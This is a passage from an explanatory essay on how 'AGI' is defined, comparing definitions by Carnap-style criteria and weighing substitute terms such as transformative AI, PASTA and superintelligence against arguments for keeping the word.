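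If people have merely confused several concepts, they can replace the word. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called one way of doing this explication. In his 1950 definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, it turns "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". His example was the replacement of "warmer" by "higher in temperature". The new concept should meet four requirements:

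- Similarity: things that feel warmer usually do have a higher temperature.
- Exactness: a thermometer gives clear rules for using the concept.
- Fruitfulness: temperature appears in general laws, such as the one relating the pressure and volume of a gas.
- Simplicity: the rules and the laws are easy to state.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity is the last of Carnap's criteria and only decides between candidates that do equally well on the others. The similarity criterion keeps the new concept tied to the subject of the old one. The profit threshold of about $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on was fairly exact and very simple, but it had little to do with what anyone else meant by AGI. Carnap's method also doesn't require banning the old word. People still say that one room is warmer than another, and physicists use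 "temperature" in their calculations.

### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones asks how well each kind of definition would settle, in public, whether a given system is an AGI. He sorts the definitions into five families, adds the view that nobody should define AGI at all, and scores an example of each on five criteria.

| Family and example | Has a clear test | Requires breadth | States the role of autonomy | States the standard of comparison | Stays stable over time |
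|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks (his own composite) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Range of mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
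| Refusal to define AGI | Low | – | – | – | – |

He also records who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who decides that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check the result, and who may change the rules. He doesn't score these, because a company's financial interest doesn't make its definition false. But he thinks a public standard needs more than technical merit. People would be suspicious, for example, of a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

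None of the definitions gets a high mark for stability. Chollet's puzzles lose marks because the second version was much harder than the first, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

Aguilera Briones then tests the common claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim can succeed only under the first family, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under the economic definition, it can't be judged without evidence about jobs, and under the next three it fails. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require a system to match that adult across ten abilities, so counting only the tasks that AI wins leaves out the hardest part of the comparison.

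The verdicts are based on sources from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC Prize competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on a later version, so the rejection under Chollet's definition may be out of date.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, invented the criteria and did all the scoring, and he says this can't validate the method. Nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores, though he publishes his rules so that they can try. He also wrote the example for the lowest-scoring family of definitions, combining common claims that don't specify which tasks or which people. A definition that specified both could keep the basic idea and score much better.

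The marks don't show which definition is best either. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and Chollet's get identical marks, although the first gives credit for knowledge and the second tries to exclude its influence. Aguilera Briones also accepts that the weights would change if the definition were used for a different purpose. For example, some false alarms are acceptable in a definition meant to trigger early precautions, but not in one used to decide who owns a technology.

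### What the substitutes fix

Most proposed replacements specify one or two of the properties that "AGI" mixes. Some of the definitions in this table come from AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk. PASTA is Holden Karnofsky's abbreviation for a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

| Term | Generality | Level | Agency | Effect | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
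| Human-level AI | Most cognitive problems | An average person's | No | No | Which problems, and how to combine the results |
| HLMI | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Works unaided, but need not have goals of its own | No | Which workers, and whether "every task" includes every occupation |
| Transformative AI | No | No | No | As large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | What kind of system would cause it |
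| PASTA | Science and technology only | Enough to automate human research | No | Explosive progress, as a prediction | How much human help may remain |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Most relevant fields | Above a Nobel Prize winner | Works alone for days or weeks | No | Which fields are relevant |
| General-purpose AI | A wide range of distinct tasks | "Competently" | No | No | How wide, and how competent |
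| Superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | Far above people | No | No | How far, and which domains |

"Transformative AI" avoids arguments about minds and includes systems that are brilliant at research but useless at other jobs. But Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the term doesn't specify which systems would transform society. People couldn't be sure it applied until the change had begun, which is a disadvantage in a term meant for warnings. PASTA is more useful in advance because it names the work that would cause the change.

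Todd likes "human-level AI" because it states the standard and is obviously vague. But he worries that it would mislead people about systems with jagged abilities, which could transform society without seeming much like a person.

Exact numbers don't always remove the vagueness. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Suppose the median programmer fixes 10 bugs a week and the best fixes 40. The best is 30 ahead, so a superintelligence would need to be 60 ahead of the best, at 100 bugs a week. But the best is also four times as fast as the median, and doubling the gap as a ratio means multiplying 40 by four twice, which gives 640. The definition doesn't specify whether to use differences or ratios, and for work such as running a company there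 may be no natural scale at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI avoid both "AGI" and "human-level". In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that each phrase could reasonably mean several things, so they prefer to spell out the meaning they need. "General intelligence" might refer to the abilities that let humans build a civilisation, or to the point at which people start arguing about whether AI is smarter than they are. ChatGPT might already qualify under the second meaning, though they thought in 2025 that it was probably still less general at reasoning than a child.

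They use "superhuman AI" for a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. They use "superintelligence" for a system that no group of people could compete with in any practically important domain. They compare this with chess, where nobody can say exactly when computers began to play at a human level, but it had happened by the time computers could easily beat the world champion.

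This choice suits their argument because they can discuss what a far more capable system would do without first settling what ChatGPT is. But their definition of superhuman AI still relies on the idea of generality, since it also requires whatever "spark of generality" separates humans from chimpanzees, and they admit that nobody knows what would produce it. Their terms also help little with narrow dangers such as the virus designer.

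### The case for keeping it

The simplest reason to keep "AGI" is that people already use it. Todd notes that almost all internet searches on the subject are for "AI" or "AGI", while "transformative AI" never caught on. But he also reports that only about 70% of people at the largest AI conference, and about 10% of the public, seemed to know what the letters stand for. The word is familiar mainly to people who follow the debate, and they could learn a replacement.

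People who discuss the subject every day also need a short term. In the LessWrong discussion *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore?*, commenters argue that nobody will repeat a full definition in every comment. One had tried to write a better definition and found that it depended on a theory of how AI would change the world, so people with other theories wanted other definitions. Any replacement word would face the same problem and add another meaning to explain.

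Todd defends the human level as a natural place to draw the line, though he grants that any line is somewhat arbitrary because generality and ability are both matters of degree. He thinks AI with a narrower range than people will remain a tool, while a system that can do almost everything a person can could act independently and add to the workforce, which might lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing control. He therefore objects to announcements that AGI is already here, because listeners will see that little has changed and conclude that AGI was never important. His argument relies on agency as well as breadth, since a system that only answers questions would still be a tool even if it could answer any question.

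In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, Willison once saw an advantage in the term's vagueness. He wanted to tell the public that ChatGPT was "just" a language model and nothing like the AI in films, and "ChatGPT isn't AGI" seemed a quick way to make that point without anyone disputing it. People now dispute such statements about the newest models, as Toner's account would predict.

A compromise is to keep the word and add a qualifier. Morris and colleagues did this with "Emerging AGI" and "Competent AGI". Richard Ngo proposed adding a length of time. A "one-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person a second, such as recognising an object in a picture, and a "one-month AGI" can do most tasks that take a month, such as developing a new app. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, instead describes general-purpose AI as "human-competitive"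 or "expert-competitive". A listener can tell from such labels roughly how capable a system is, but "most tasks" still hides how uneven its abilities are.

The LessWrong discussion also contains a deeper reason to keep the word. Some contributors believe that general intelligence is a single real thing, which humans have and current language models lack. On this view, a system might imitate it well on familiar tasks but fail on unfamiliar ones. One contributor compares this with approximating a mathematical function. For example, the formula x − x³/6 approximates sin x well near zero. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.4792, compared with a true value of 0.4794, but at x = 5 it gives about −15.8, compared with about −0.96.

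If general intelligence is like this, a list of milestones would leave out what connects them. If people found that a system had general intelligence, they would know, without testing it on each job, that it could automate research and most other work. Finding that a system lacked general intelligence would be less informative, because the system could still be transformative or deadly. But nobody has a test for general intelligence in this sense, and the contributors disagree about whether it exists. Researchers could look for it by checking whether some measurable feature of a system predicts its success on many kinds of task far from its training. Until they find such a feature, calling a system "a real AGI" in this sense is a guess about tasks that nobody has tried.
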